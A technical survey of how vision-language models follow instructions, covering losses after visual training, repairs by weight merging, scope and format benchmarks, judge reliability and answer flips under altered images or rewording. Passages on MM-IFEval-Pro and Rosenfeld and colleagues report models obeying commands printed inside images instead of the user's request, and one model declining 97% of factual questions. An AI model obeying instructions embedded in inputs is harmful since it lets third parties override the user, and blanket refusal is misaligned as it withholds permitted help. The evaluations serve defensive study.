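In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) at Tohoku University tested whether visual training weakened instruction following. They used GPT-4V to caption 5,000 photographs and GPT-4 to write a question and two answers for each. One answer followed an output rule borrowed from IFEval and the other ignored it. This gave four training sets: images with and without format instructions, and captions with and without them. They trained two backbones, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on each set.

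The test used only text and measured whether a model would follow instructions that conflicted with its usual responses. The model had to sort short texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and reply only with the label assigned to that class. The labels were natural ("positive" for a positive review), neutral ("foo") or reversed ("negative" for a positive review). A model that classifies the review correctly but ignores the assigned labels can pass when they are natural but fails when they are reversed.

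The score compares the words of the reply with the required label. Precision P is the share of the reply's words that belong to the label, recall R is the share of the label's words that appear in the reply, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct reply is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive", the scoring drops "the" and counts four words. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F₁ is 0.4. The model judged the review correctly but scored low because it didn't reply with the label alone.

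Every trained model scored below its original backbone except Llama 2-Chat trained on captions with format instructions. With both backbones, models trained with format instructions scored higher than those trained without them, whether the examples contained images or captions. Training on text alone can therefore cause the loss too if the examples lack format instructions, which weakens the case for blaming the images in the comparison with Tülu.

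The researchers also mixed their 5,000 image examples containing format instructions into LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a widely used training set in which they found no explicit format instructions. The additions made up about 3% of the mixture and raised F₁ for both backbones. Scores on a general test of image understanding fell from 50.4% to 49.4% with Llama 2-Chat and rose from 45.4% to 49.0% with Llama 3.1. The F₁ improvement took little added data, even though the added rules (about length or capital letters, for instance) differed from the labelling task in the test.

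F₁ falls both when a model adds extra words and when it gives the wrong label, and recall helps to separate the two. With Llama 3.1, the added examples barely changed recall (66.9% to 67.4%), so F₁ rose mostly because replies got shorter. With Llama 2-Chat, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the model also gave the required label more often. That 49.9% is about what a model would score by always giving the same one of the two possible labels, although Shiono and colleagues describe recall without the added examples as high.

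### Attempts to restore the backbone

Since the original backbone still exists, one obvious repair is to blend its weights back into the vision-language model. In its simplest form, weight merging is an average:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{VLM}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{text}}$$

Here θ stands for the weights of each model and λ for the share taken from the text-only one. No training is necessary.

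In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) merged LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with its Mistral backbone, using only the weights that had changed most. Giving the backbone a share of about 0.1 recovered most of the loss on eight language tests and improved results on three of five image tests. Larger shares improved language results further but worsened image results.

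Choi and colleagues tried seven merging methods on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, and none restored Qwen2.5-VL's IFEval score. The two mildest, with text shares of 5% and 50%, did little further harm, while several of the more elaborate methods lowered the score by tens of points. The earlier study, by Ratzlaff and colleagues, tested reasoning and knowledge rather than adherence to strict rules. How closely the merged models are related may also matter, because averaging weights tends to work only for closely related models. Ratzlaff and colleagues merged LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with the backbone it came directly from, whereas Qwen2.5-VL may not descend from its text-only reference.

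Another approach uses the original backbone as a teacher. In *LinguDistill*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) gave a very small vision-language model (460 million parameters) more visual training, which lowered its average on text-only tests from 44.4% to 38.2%. Restricting the training to image examples that depend mostly on language hardly helped (38.4%). When the model was also trained to match the original backbone's word probabilities on those examples, its average stayed at 44.4%. This prevented further loss but did not restore any ability the model had lost when it first learned to use images. The model also scored lower on reading documents than it did with ordinary training (55.7% versus 59.2%). The study did not test instruction following.

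### What depends on the backbone and what on the recipe

Ratzlaff and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that the effect of visual training depends on the backbone. LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral differ only in their backbones, Vicuna and Mistral. The Mistral version did worse than its backbone on seven of eight language tests, while the Vicuna version matched or beat its backbone on most. LLaVA-1.5, which has the same Vicuna backbone but different visual training data, behaved much like LLaVA-1.6. Mistral was the stronger model to begin with, so its scores also had more room to fall. Arithmetic scores fell in all three models.

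The training recipe matters just as clearly when the backbone stays the same. Three vision-language models in Choi and colleagues' larger set share Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their reference model. On IFEval, InternVL3-8B lost 8.9 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.6, but Ovis2-8B lost 17.9. The three models that share Qwen3-8B lost between 1.8 and 5.4 points.

Even a backbone with a strong sink can lose much of its math ability in visual training. Qwen3-4B has the same Sink Strength as Qwen3-8B, and the developer's own vision-language version, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 13.9 points higher than Qwen3-4B on school arithmetic. But in *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) simply trained Qwen3-4B on captions and then on a million visual instructions, and its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 36.4%. Size gave little protection, as Qwen3-32B fell from 88.6% to 44.4%. Qwen3-4B fell less,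 to 54.2%, when the image encoder was replaced with a small vision-language model, whose output is closer to the vectors of ordinary text.

Developers can also adjust how many text-only examples they include in training. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) kept the number of training examples fixed at 186,000 and varied the share without images.

| Share of text-only examples | Llama-3.2-3B, text tests | Llama-3.2-3B, image tests | Llama-3.1-8B, text tests | Llama-3.1-8B, image tests |
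|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| 25% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 67.8% | 62.6% |
| 75% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 71.6% | 62.3% |

More text raised the text scores and did not lower the image scores below those of the 6% mixture. These backbones had no earlier instruction training, and the tests measure knowledge and comprehension, so the result is weaker evidence of whether a model keeps an existing ability to follow instructions.

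Results from models trained on text and images together from the start suggest that the loss is avoidable. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), models of up to 3 billion parameters scored about the same on 16 text tests whether or not their training included images, as long as the amount of text was the same. *More Than Seeing* (2026) likewise found closely matched average scores on 15 text tests when it replaced the images with padding.

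The results indicate that the training recipe is the main cause of the loss in format-following, since adding a few thousand examples with format instructions recovers part of it with the same backbone. The backbone affects how much a model loses under a given recipe, most visibly in reasoning. It is unclear how much the backbone also determines the IFEval losses, because the Qwen3 models that lost least also had newer recipes.

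## Testing control over what an answer covers and how it is presented

Splitting control over an answer into four parts helps to test instructions that IFEval leaves out, such as "describe only the objects, not the background". The parts are what the answer must include, what it must leave out, how much detail it gives and what format it takes. A model can succeed at one part and fail at another. Suppose a user gives that instruction for a street photograph and asks for three bullet points. A model that writes three bullet points has followed the format instruction, even if one of them describes the shopfronts in the background, which the user asked it to leave out.

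### Scoring scope

Before running a model, the tester lists what the instruction asks for (the woman, the bicycle, the dog and the van) and what it rules out (the shopfronts, the poster and the wet road). The tester then splits each reply into short statements, much as Tri-HE splits answers into triplets, and marks each one as inside or outside the scope. This gives two scores:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{statements outside the scope}}{\text{all statements}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{requested items mentioned}}{\text{all requested items}}$$

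| Reply | Statements | Outside the scope | Leakage | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A woman stands beside a red bicycle, with a dog near her and a white van at the kerb." | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| B: Reply A, plus "Behind them, brick shopfronts line a street still wet from rain." | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 100% |
| C: "A red bicycle." | 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| D: "A woman rides a red bicycle. A dog and a white van are nearby." | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

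Replies A and B have the same coverage, so coverage doesn't detect the added background. Replies A and C have the same leakage, so leakage doesn't detect the three absent objects. Using only coverage would favour models that describe everything, while using only leakage would favour models that say almost nothing. Reply D gets perfect scores although the woman isn't riding, so the tester also has to check whether the statements are true.

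Low leakage doesn't prove that the instruction had any effect, because a model might leave out the background without being told to. The tester can check for this effect by also asking for the background without the objects, and counting a photograph as a success only if the model obeys both instructions. Paired accuracy in WhatIfVis uses the same idea.

*AnyCap Project* (2025) uses one number instead of two. Its test of controllable captioning (describing an image, video or sound as the user specifies) lists the key points that an instruction calls for, and GPT-4o finds which of them appear in the caption. The score is a density:

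$$\text{KPD} = \frac{\text{key points matched}}{\text{words in the caption}} \times 100$$

If each of the four objects is a key point, reply A scores 4/19 × 100 = 21.1 and reply B scores 4/30 × 100 = 13.3, so the added background lowers the score as it should. But reply C scores highest, at 33.3, although it leaves out most of what the user wanted. On the image captions in the test, GPT-4o averaged 2.89 key points per 100 words. A separate 8-billion-parameter model that rewrites captions to fit the instruction raised this to 4.54. We can't tell from the density alone whether the rewritten captions cover more key points or are just shorter.

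The project lists an instruction type for adding or suppressing background details, but only for video. Its main results for images cover the position and appearance of objects, the choice of particular objects, and viewpoint, so they don't show how well GPT-4o would obey the street instruction.

### What the published tests measure

*MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 prompts about images, and most of the prompts combine several requests. In one, the model has to imagine being the dog in the picture and list two objects the dog can see without moving its head, in bullet points and within 20 words. GPT-4o marks each part of the reply, and the parts add up to ten points. GPT-4o's own reply to this prompt got eight because it listed a car that the dog couldn't see. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 also got eight, but for listing three objects instead of two.

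When a prompt has two parts and one asks for a description, the description is worth six of the ten points. Reply B would probably get six, with full marks for describing the objects and none for the instruction to leave out the background. MIA-Bench also puts instructions to mention something and instructions not to mention something in a single category, so its published scores don't separate the two.

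*MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-IFEval, which has more requirements per prompt than MIA-Bench. Of its 400 questions, 300 concern how the model composes its answer and 100 depend more on what the image shows. The composition questions average 5.1 requirements each, compared with 2.6 in MIA-Bench.

He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, object that a model can satisfy many of MM-IFEval's requirements without using the image. A reply that contradicts the photograph can still have the right tone and length, so the score partly measures the backbone's language skill. Their test, VC-IFEval, has 300 items with requirements that depend on the image. One example asks the model to describe a busy street but "focus only on the actions of pedestrians while ignoring vehicles and buildings", much like the instruction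 about the street photograph.

VC-IFEval combines two judgments by GPT-4o. One is whether the reply meets the requirements (CFA), and the other is whether the model's reply with the image is better than its reply without it (IIS). The final score is their average over N items:

$$S = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\text{CFA}_i + \text{IIS}_i)$$

Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 67.3%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 57.3% and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B 50.1%. Each score averages the share of items on which the model meets the requirements and the share on which it benefits from the image, so it isn't the share of instructions the model obeyed. A model with 40% on the first and 80% on the second scores 60%, the same as one with 60% on both.

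*MM-IFEval-Pro* uses only rules that a program can check. Its 1,279 items, in Chinese and English, average three requirements each, drawn from 52 types such as word limits, banned words and valid tables. The researchers kept an ordinary item only if a vision-language model's reply passed every rule. This removes impossible combinations of rules, but probably also some that are just hard. The same paper gives scores for two open models on three of the tests.

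| Test | Items | Checked by | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench | 400 | Judge model | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| MM-IFEval | 400 | Rules and judge model | 58.7% | 47.1% |
| MM-IFEval-Pro | 1,279 | Rules | 78.7% | 64.6% |

GPT-4o scored highest, with 88.6%, of the 29 models that Qian and colleagues tested on MIA-Bench in 2024. Two small open models now score within a few points of that, so the benchmark is probably no longer useful for distinguishing between strong models.

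Scores from different papers are hard to compare even on the same test. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports 68.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B on MM-IFEval, almost ten points more than the table. Its score is four points lower on the image-dependent questions (47% against 51%) but 14 points higher on the composition questions (75.2% against 61.3%). A different judge model or different settings could explain these differences.

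### Rules and judges

Rules are best for anything a program can count or match. A program that checks whether a reply has more than 20 words, for example, gives the same result every time. But a rule about content can check only the words. A tester could ban "shopfront", "poster" and "road", and a model could write "there are stores behind her" and pass. Xu and colleagues found that models do this, avoiding the forbidden word but paraphrasing the content.

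A judge model can recognize that "stores" means the shopfronts, but it makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues had three people label 630 judgments about whether a reply met a requirement. GPT-5 agreed with the majority 88.9% of the time and the open model GLM-4.5V 84.9%. If a judge marked the eight statements in reply B with GPT-5's accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 39% of the time (0.889⁸). An average over hundreds of replies is more reliable than any one reply's score, unless most of the judge's errors go in the same direction.

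He and colleagues report 90% agreement between people and their judge. However, they used replies that were meant to break requirements, and checked only whether the violations the judge reported were real. This doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. Missed violations matter more when testing scope, because if the judge overlooks a shopfront that the model should have left out, the model will seem to have followed the instruction.

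Xu and colleagues combine the two methods. For a word limit, a judge model extracts the limit from the instruction and a program counts the words. For content, the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of grading the whole reply. Scope scoring can work the same way, with people checking a sample of the scores.

### When the image contains a task of its own

Some items in *MM-IFEval-Pro* test whether a model follows the user's request when the image contains a different instruction. The image shows a printed task, and the user asks the model only to transcribe it. In one example, the printed task is to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, and the user typed "Please recognize and output all the text in the image." Qwen3-VL-8B read the text correctly but carried out the printed task, answering "Negative".

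A program checks these items with the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The reply passes if this number, divided by the length of the text, is below 0.1. The text in the restaurant task has about 200 characters, so a one-word answer fails by a wide margin and a transcription with a few misread letters passes. But a perfect transcription that opens with "The text in the image reads:" would also fail, because the opening adds nearly 30 characters. Some of the failures may therefore come from introductions like this.

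The researchers published each model's overall score with and without these items, but not the score on the items alone. We can estimate it. If the printed tasks make up a share s of the test, and a model scores a without them and o with them, its score on the printed tasks is

$$x = a - \frac{a-o}{s}$$

MiniCPM-V-4.5's score rose from 73.4% to 76.8% when the researchers included the printed tasks. Its score on the printed tasks alone (x) can't exceed 100%, so these tasks must make up a share (s) of at least 13% of all tasks. The last two columns give x for shares of 13% and 25%.

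| Model | Without printed tasks | With printed tasks | Estimate if s = 13% | Estimate if s = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.6% | 74.5% | 74% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.2% | 78.7% | 62% | 71% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.5% | 64.6% | 25% | 47% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 71.4% | 64.7% | 20% | 45% |

The models differ far more on the printed tasks than on the rest of the test, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model on the other items, isn't the best on these. So a good general score for following instructions doesn't reliably predict whether a model will treat printed words as content or as a command. The test doesn't include a version where the user pastes the same task as text and asks for a copy, so we can't tell whether printing the task in an image makes the mistake more likely.

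### Frontier models and what they should leave out

The most recent results for frontier models come from tests on video. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 306 instructions about clips of under two minutes, most with four to seven requirements. Content requirements specify what an answer should include, leave out, emphasize or summarize.

| Model | Content requirements met | Format requirements met | Whole instruction obeyed |
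|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 71.0% | 91.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.8% | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.3% | 81.4% | 27.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 40.6% | 47.1% | 5.6% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4 met about 87% of all requirements but fully obeyed only about half of the instructions. These figures are consistent, since a model with an independent 87% chance of meeting each of five requirements would meet all five about 50% of the time. When the two models failed an instruction, they usually broke just one requirement.

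*SO-Bench* tests control over format by asking models to put information from images into a prescribed data structure. It also found persistent errors in both open and frontier models.

Requirements to leave something out were among the hardest in the video test. When instructions had at most three requirements, the models followed 35% of those to exclude content and 57% of those to include it. When instructions had six or more, they followed 53% and 47%, respectively. Extra requirements are unlikely to make exclusion easier, so the two groups of instructions probably contain exclusions of different difficulty, and neither exclusion rate is a reliable estimate.

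Another experiment suggests that models give low priority to instructions to leave something out. Xu and colleagues wrote 100 instructions that no reply could satisfy, such as one that requires the ingredients in a cooking video but allows noun phrases to refer only to people or utensils. The ten models pointed out the conflict in 60 of 1,000 replies. In a closer reading of 152 replies, 25 clearly favored either a demand to include something or a ban, and 23 of those favored the demand.

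### Length, detail and invented content

Requirements on length and content can also conflict. Xu and colleagues found that models often exceeded a word limit to fit in visual details, or kept to the limit by dropping details the instruction required. A tester should therefore measure coverage at a fixed length.

With suitable training, a vision-language model can control length quite precisely. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionSmiths*, trained a model of LLaVA's design to take a number for the length of the caption, like the position of a slider. The number ℓ runs from 0 for the shortest captions to 1 for the longest and blends two learned vectors:

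$$E = \ell\,E_1 + (1-\ell)\,E_0$$

The model receives E with the image. In a comparison on COCO photographs, sliders for length and two other properties gave a length mismatch of 1.6, compared with 13.8 when each property had five fixed settings and 9.7 when each had a hundred. The researchers describe the mismatch as a difference in tokens, but COCO captions are only about ten words long, so an average error of 9.7 tokens seems too large and the figures may be squared differences. In either case, the sliders clearly controlled length better. Typing "about 30 words" is a different kind of instruction, and the study doesn't show how well a model would follow it.

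The same sliders can make a caption denser, with more nouns and adjectives for its length, or make its vocabulary rarer, for example by replacing "bird" with "blue jay". Saito and colleagues acknowledge that their model invents content in long captions.

Some increase in errors with length is unavoidable, because longer replies contain more statements. If each statement has a 5% chance of being false, a reply with four statements has a 19% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply with 20 has a 64% chance. It would be more serious if the error rate per statement also rose with length, because the model had run out of details it could identify clearly in the image and was continuing from prior knowledge. A tester can check for this by asking for descriptions of 20, 60 and 180 words and comparing the share of false statements. If the share stays level, the longer replies contain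 more errors only because they contain more statements.

The style scores in *AnyCap Project* don't separate departures from the instruction from invented content, because GPT-4o gave each caption a single grade from 0 to 4 that covered both. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it averaged 1.91 on requests for brief captions and 1.86 on requests for detailed ones. The brief captions might have lost marks for being too long and the detailed ones for inventing things, or both might have lost marks for the same reasons.

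### Text-only models miss their targets too

Models can be hard to control even when a task involves no image. Cheng and colleagues tested their definition of controllability on three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Only Gemma3-4B accepts images, and these tasks used none. In one task, the user requests a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate model scores the result. The user then reports the score, says whether the text was too formal or too informal, and lets the model try again, for five turns in all.

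The researchers counted a target as controllable if the model could hit it, within a tolerance, from at least 90% of opening prompts. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could do this for the whole range of formality. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The feedback often made a model overshoot, going from too formal to too informal or the reverse.

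Larger models did better, but not well. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while picking a formality at random would miss by 0.33.

The models also had trouble controlling length. When the researchers asked for a string of 1 to 10 characters, the best model, Gemma3-4B, could reliably produce only 80% of the lengths, even with five examples. When they asked for a sentence with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B could reach 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B sometimes responded with stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox.

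These tasks are odd, and counting characters is unusually hard for language models because they work with tokens rather than letters. The models are also small. Still, if a vision-language model of the same size misses a target length, the cause may be a weakness it shares with text-only models.

### Is scope harder to control with images?

There is almost no direct evidence for the claim, often made, that scope is harder to control with images than with text. None of the tests in this section gives one model the same scope instruction for a photograph and for an equivalent text. The 20-point gap between content and format requirements in the video test isn't evidence either, because both kinds of requirement were tested on video. Deciding what belongs in a summary may well be harder than producing a valid table even when the source is a written report.

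Comparing scores from image tests and text tests can lead to opposite conclusions. *MM-IFEval-Pro* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.9% on IFEval, which uses only text. Compared with that score, the model's 58.7% on MM-IFEval suggests that images make it much worse at following instructions, while its 84.9% on MIA-Bench suggests that they have no such effect. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the image, because the tests also differ in their questions, number of requirements and scoring.

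WhatIfVis provides the closest matched comparison between text and images. It instructed models either to use the evidence they were given or to ignore it, and small open models followed these opposite instructions far more often when the evidence was a sentence than when it was an image. However, the instructions concerned which source to believe rather than which parts of a scene to describe.

Images add many tokens to a model's input, but the number of tokens alone doesn't seem to have much effect on whether an answer covers what it should. Xu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B by changing the resolution of the video. The model met 56.2% of content requirements when the input averaged about 1,800 tokens and 57.3% when it averaged about 11,400. However, a sharper picture also shows more detail, which could have helped the model and hidden some harm from the extra tokens.

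A direct test would take fairly little work. The tester asks a model to describe everything in the street photograph, then pastes that description into a new conversation and asks for only the objects. In a third run, the model gets the photograph with the same restriction. Since the description comes from the model's own reading of the picture, a misread object affects both restricted runs. Higher leakage or lower coverage with the photograph would then be evidence that the image makes scope harder to control. The comparison would slightly favour the text, because the description already divides the scene into phrases, and deleting a phrase about shopfronts is easier than deciding where the background begins.

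## Testing how much answers vary and whether confidence can be trusted

Suppose a user asks what colour the bicycle in a street photograph is, then asks again after a messaging app has compressed the photograph. The answer should stay the same. If it changes, the compression may be the cause, or the model's answers may vary even when the input is identical. A tester can tell which by first asking the same question about the original photograph several times.

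### Separating flips from chance

Language models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so two runs on one input can differ. Making the model always take the most probable token removes most, and sometimes all, of this variation. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated one complete experiment on an open model with this setting, and all 1,040 outputs matched. Commercial services don't always offer the setting, and their answers can vary a little even with it.

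An answer flip is a change of answer after a change to the input that should not matter. To count flips, the tester asks every question once, repeats it exactly, and then asks it with a harmless alteration:

$$\text{flips beyond chance} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the alteration} - \text{answers changed in the exact repeat}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 multiple-choice questions about photographs. Asking the same questions again with the same photographs changes 8 answers (4%), and shifting every photograph three pixels to the left changes 26 (13%). The shift therefore accounts for about nine of those 13 percentage points. The answers before and after the shift compare as follows.

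| Original photograph | Shifted photograph | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 35 |

The model gets 150 questions right each time, so its accuracy stays at 75% even though 26 answers change. The 11 answers that become wrong and the 11 that become right cancel out in the accuracy, but they all count as flips.

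Some studies make many altered copies of each image and count a flip if any copy changes the answer. These studies also need to run the unaltered image as many times, because answers can change between identical runs. If every answer had a 1% chance of changing in each run, the answer would change at least once in 15 runs of the unaltered image on about 14% of questions (1 − 0.99¹⁵).

### Shifting the picture by a few pixels

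Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 altered copies of each image. They moved the image sideways by up to 16 pixels, shrank it to 90%, rotated it by 30 degrees, added or cropped a thin border, or printed short text near the middle. The questions had short fixed answers such as "yes" or "B", and random sampling was turned off. The table shows results on NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about everyday photographs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were tested on only the first 560 images.

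| Model | Answers changed by an average alteration | Images with a flip, sideways shifts only | Images with a flip, any alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 23% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6% | 14% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 24% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 17% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 19% | 93% |

GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from the printed texts, which changed its answer on 92% of the images. Some of these texts were commands, such as an instruction to answer "I don't know". Following a printed command is a problem, but adding one to an image isn't a harmless change like a small shift. When images were only shifted sideways, GPT-4o changed its answer about as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

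In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly said that a picture showed two monarch butterflies, then said "no" after the picture was shifted by two pixels. Its probability for "yes" often changed a lot after such shifts, so the original probability had not simply been close to 50%. One likely reason is that the encoder cuts a picture into patches at fixed positions, so a two-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch even though the picture looks the same to a person.

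The flips cluster on certain images. If each of the 27 alterations had an independent 7% chance of changing Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, the answer would change at least once on 86% of the images, but it did so on only 36%. The model also tended to be more accurate when visual changes didn't alter its answer, getting 88% of those NaturalBench questions right compared with 79% overall. These figures imply an accuracy of about 56% on the remaining questions, where guessing would give about half. A tester without an answer key can therefore use flips to find questions on which a model does little better than guessing.

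Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the stability of small models to predict whether a larger one would be right. They recorded which kinds of alteration changed the open models' answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier on three quarters of the data to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly. On the remaining quarter, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it picked were correct. Using Gemini's own confidence instead identified only 21% of the correct answers at the same precision.

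If Gemini answered 1,000 questions and got 820 right, this would mean accepting about 357 answers, 29 of them wrong. A random selection of 357 answers would include about 64 wrong ones. The method needs training questions with known answers and many runs of every small model. It works even though the models' stability patterns are only weakly correlated (0.11 to 0.35 between pairs of open models).

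### Flip rates for frontier models

Jung and colleagues tested newer models on physics questions that require several steps of reasoning about a diagram or scene. They made the images slightly brighter or darker.

| Model | Accuracy, original images | Questions with at least one flip in 15 copies | Lowest possible flip rate per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
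| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 4.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8's 21.7% is the share of questions on which its answer changed for at least one of 15 altered copies. It is not the chance that a single alteration, such as slightly darkening the photograph, changes the answer. The last column divides the rate by 15, which gives the flip rate per copy if every unstable question flipped on only one copy. The true rate per copy lies between the last two columns.

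Chance could also account for some of the commercial models' flips, because Jung and colleagues report an exact repeat only for an open model. If GPT-5.5's answers changed by chance in 0.7% of runs, spread evenly over the questions, 15 runs would produce a flip rate of about 10% with no change in brightness. For Claude Opus 4.8, chance changes in 1.6% of runs would be enough to produce its flip rate. The flips are probably not all chance, since 31 of GPT-5.5's 41 flips were on questions that also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 20 expected if the two models' flips were unrelated. But some questions may be borderline for every model, and those would also flip more often by chance.

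Flip rates also depend on the questions. In similar searches for a flip, Qwen3-VL-8B flipped on 43% to 44% of physics questions and 44% to 58% of medical ones, but only 15% to 19% of questions about robot scenes. The medical set excluded questions that a model could answer without the image, which probably left harder ones. None of these figures is a general flip rate for photographs.

Long written reasoning contains many points where the two most probable tokens have similar probabilities, so a small change to the image has more chances to change the answer. In one robot scene, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text for both versions of the image until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and it ended with different answers. Jung and colleagues found that the top two tokens' probabilities were within 0.3 of each other 93% of the time where the two versions diverged, compared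 with 12% elsewhere.

This may be why confidence predicts flips well in one study and poorly in the other. For the one-word answers in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence correlated at 0.76 with visual stability. For the long answers in the other study, a small gap between the top two tokens in the original run was a poor predictor of which questions would flip.

### Rewording the question

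Text-only models also change their answers when a user rewords the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 language models on reworded questions with random sampling turned off. Two automatic filters removed rewordings that changed the meaning, and people who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the filters 92% to 98% of the time. The table gives the share of questions on which different wordings led to different verdicts. The possible verdicts were correct, incorrect or declined for the two sets of factual questions, and correct or incorrect for mathematics.

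| Model | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6% | 31.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 33.3% | 22.1% | 18.1% |

Across all 13 models, the shares ranged from 4% to 48%. Accuracy scores can hide this variation. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when the researchers took its most common verdict across all wordings, yet the two verdicts differed on 23.1% of the questions.

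Accuracy can fall when questions are reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording school science questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by 6 to 10 points, though some answers changed from wrong to right. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 28 of 34 models did worse on reworded MMLU questions. One possible reason is that models saw the original wording of these well-known questions in training.

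Vision-language models show flip rates of a similar size when only the wording changes:

- Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on 33% of NaturalBench questions under ten rewordings, according to Rosenfeld and colleagues. A language model wrote these rewordings, and some may have changed the meaning.
- In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), three open models answered eight versions of a question about an object's colour. On average, at least one answer differed on 18% of the items.
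- *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems on microscope slides of tissue. Rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers, with no detectable change in accuracy.
- In *PSF-Med* (2026), flip rates per rewording differed elevenfold between medical models on the same questions.

The text-only rates cover about the same range, so these results don't show that a picture makes a model more sensitive to wording. But the questions and the number of rewordings differ between the two sets of tests, which could easily hide a small effect. A tester could check for one by giving the same model the same rewordings twice, once with the content as text and once as an image.

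Images add another source of flips. On NaturalBench, rewording changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer on 33% of the questions, visual changes did so on 29%, and one or the other did so on 45%. (The earlier table gives 36% for visual changes, and the two counts may cover different sets of alterations.) The combined figure would be 52% if the two kinds of flip were unrelated. The actual figure is lower, so the same questions tend to be unstable in both ways. Still, on 12% of the questions, only visual changes altered the answer.

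### Stable for the wrong reason

A low flip rate can be a bad sign. Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate on SimpleQA was only 5%, but the model declined to answer 97% of the questions. A vision-language model can also have a low flip rate because it ignores the image, since changing the pixels can't flip an answer based on the wording alone.

*Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested five versions of medical models on two sets of chest X-rays and found that the models with the lowest flip rates under rewording also most often gave the same answer with the X-ray removed. SlideChat, the most stable of the four systems for tissue slides, lost no detectable accuracy when the researchers removed the slide or swapped it for another patient's. Testers should therefore report flip rates alongside the results of the missing-image check.

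A model can also use the picture consistently and still be wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) asked pairs of opposite questions about visual illusions, so the two answers in each pair should also be opposite. GPT-5 gave opposite answers on 92% of the pairs, but both answers were right on only 61%.

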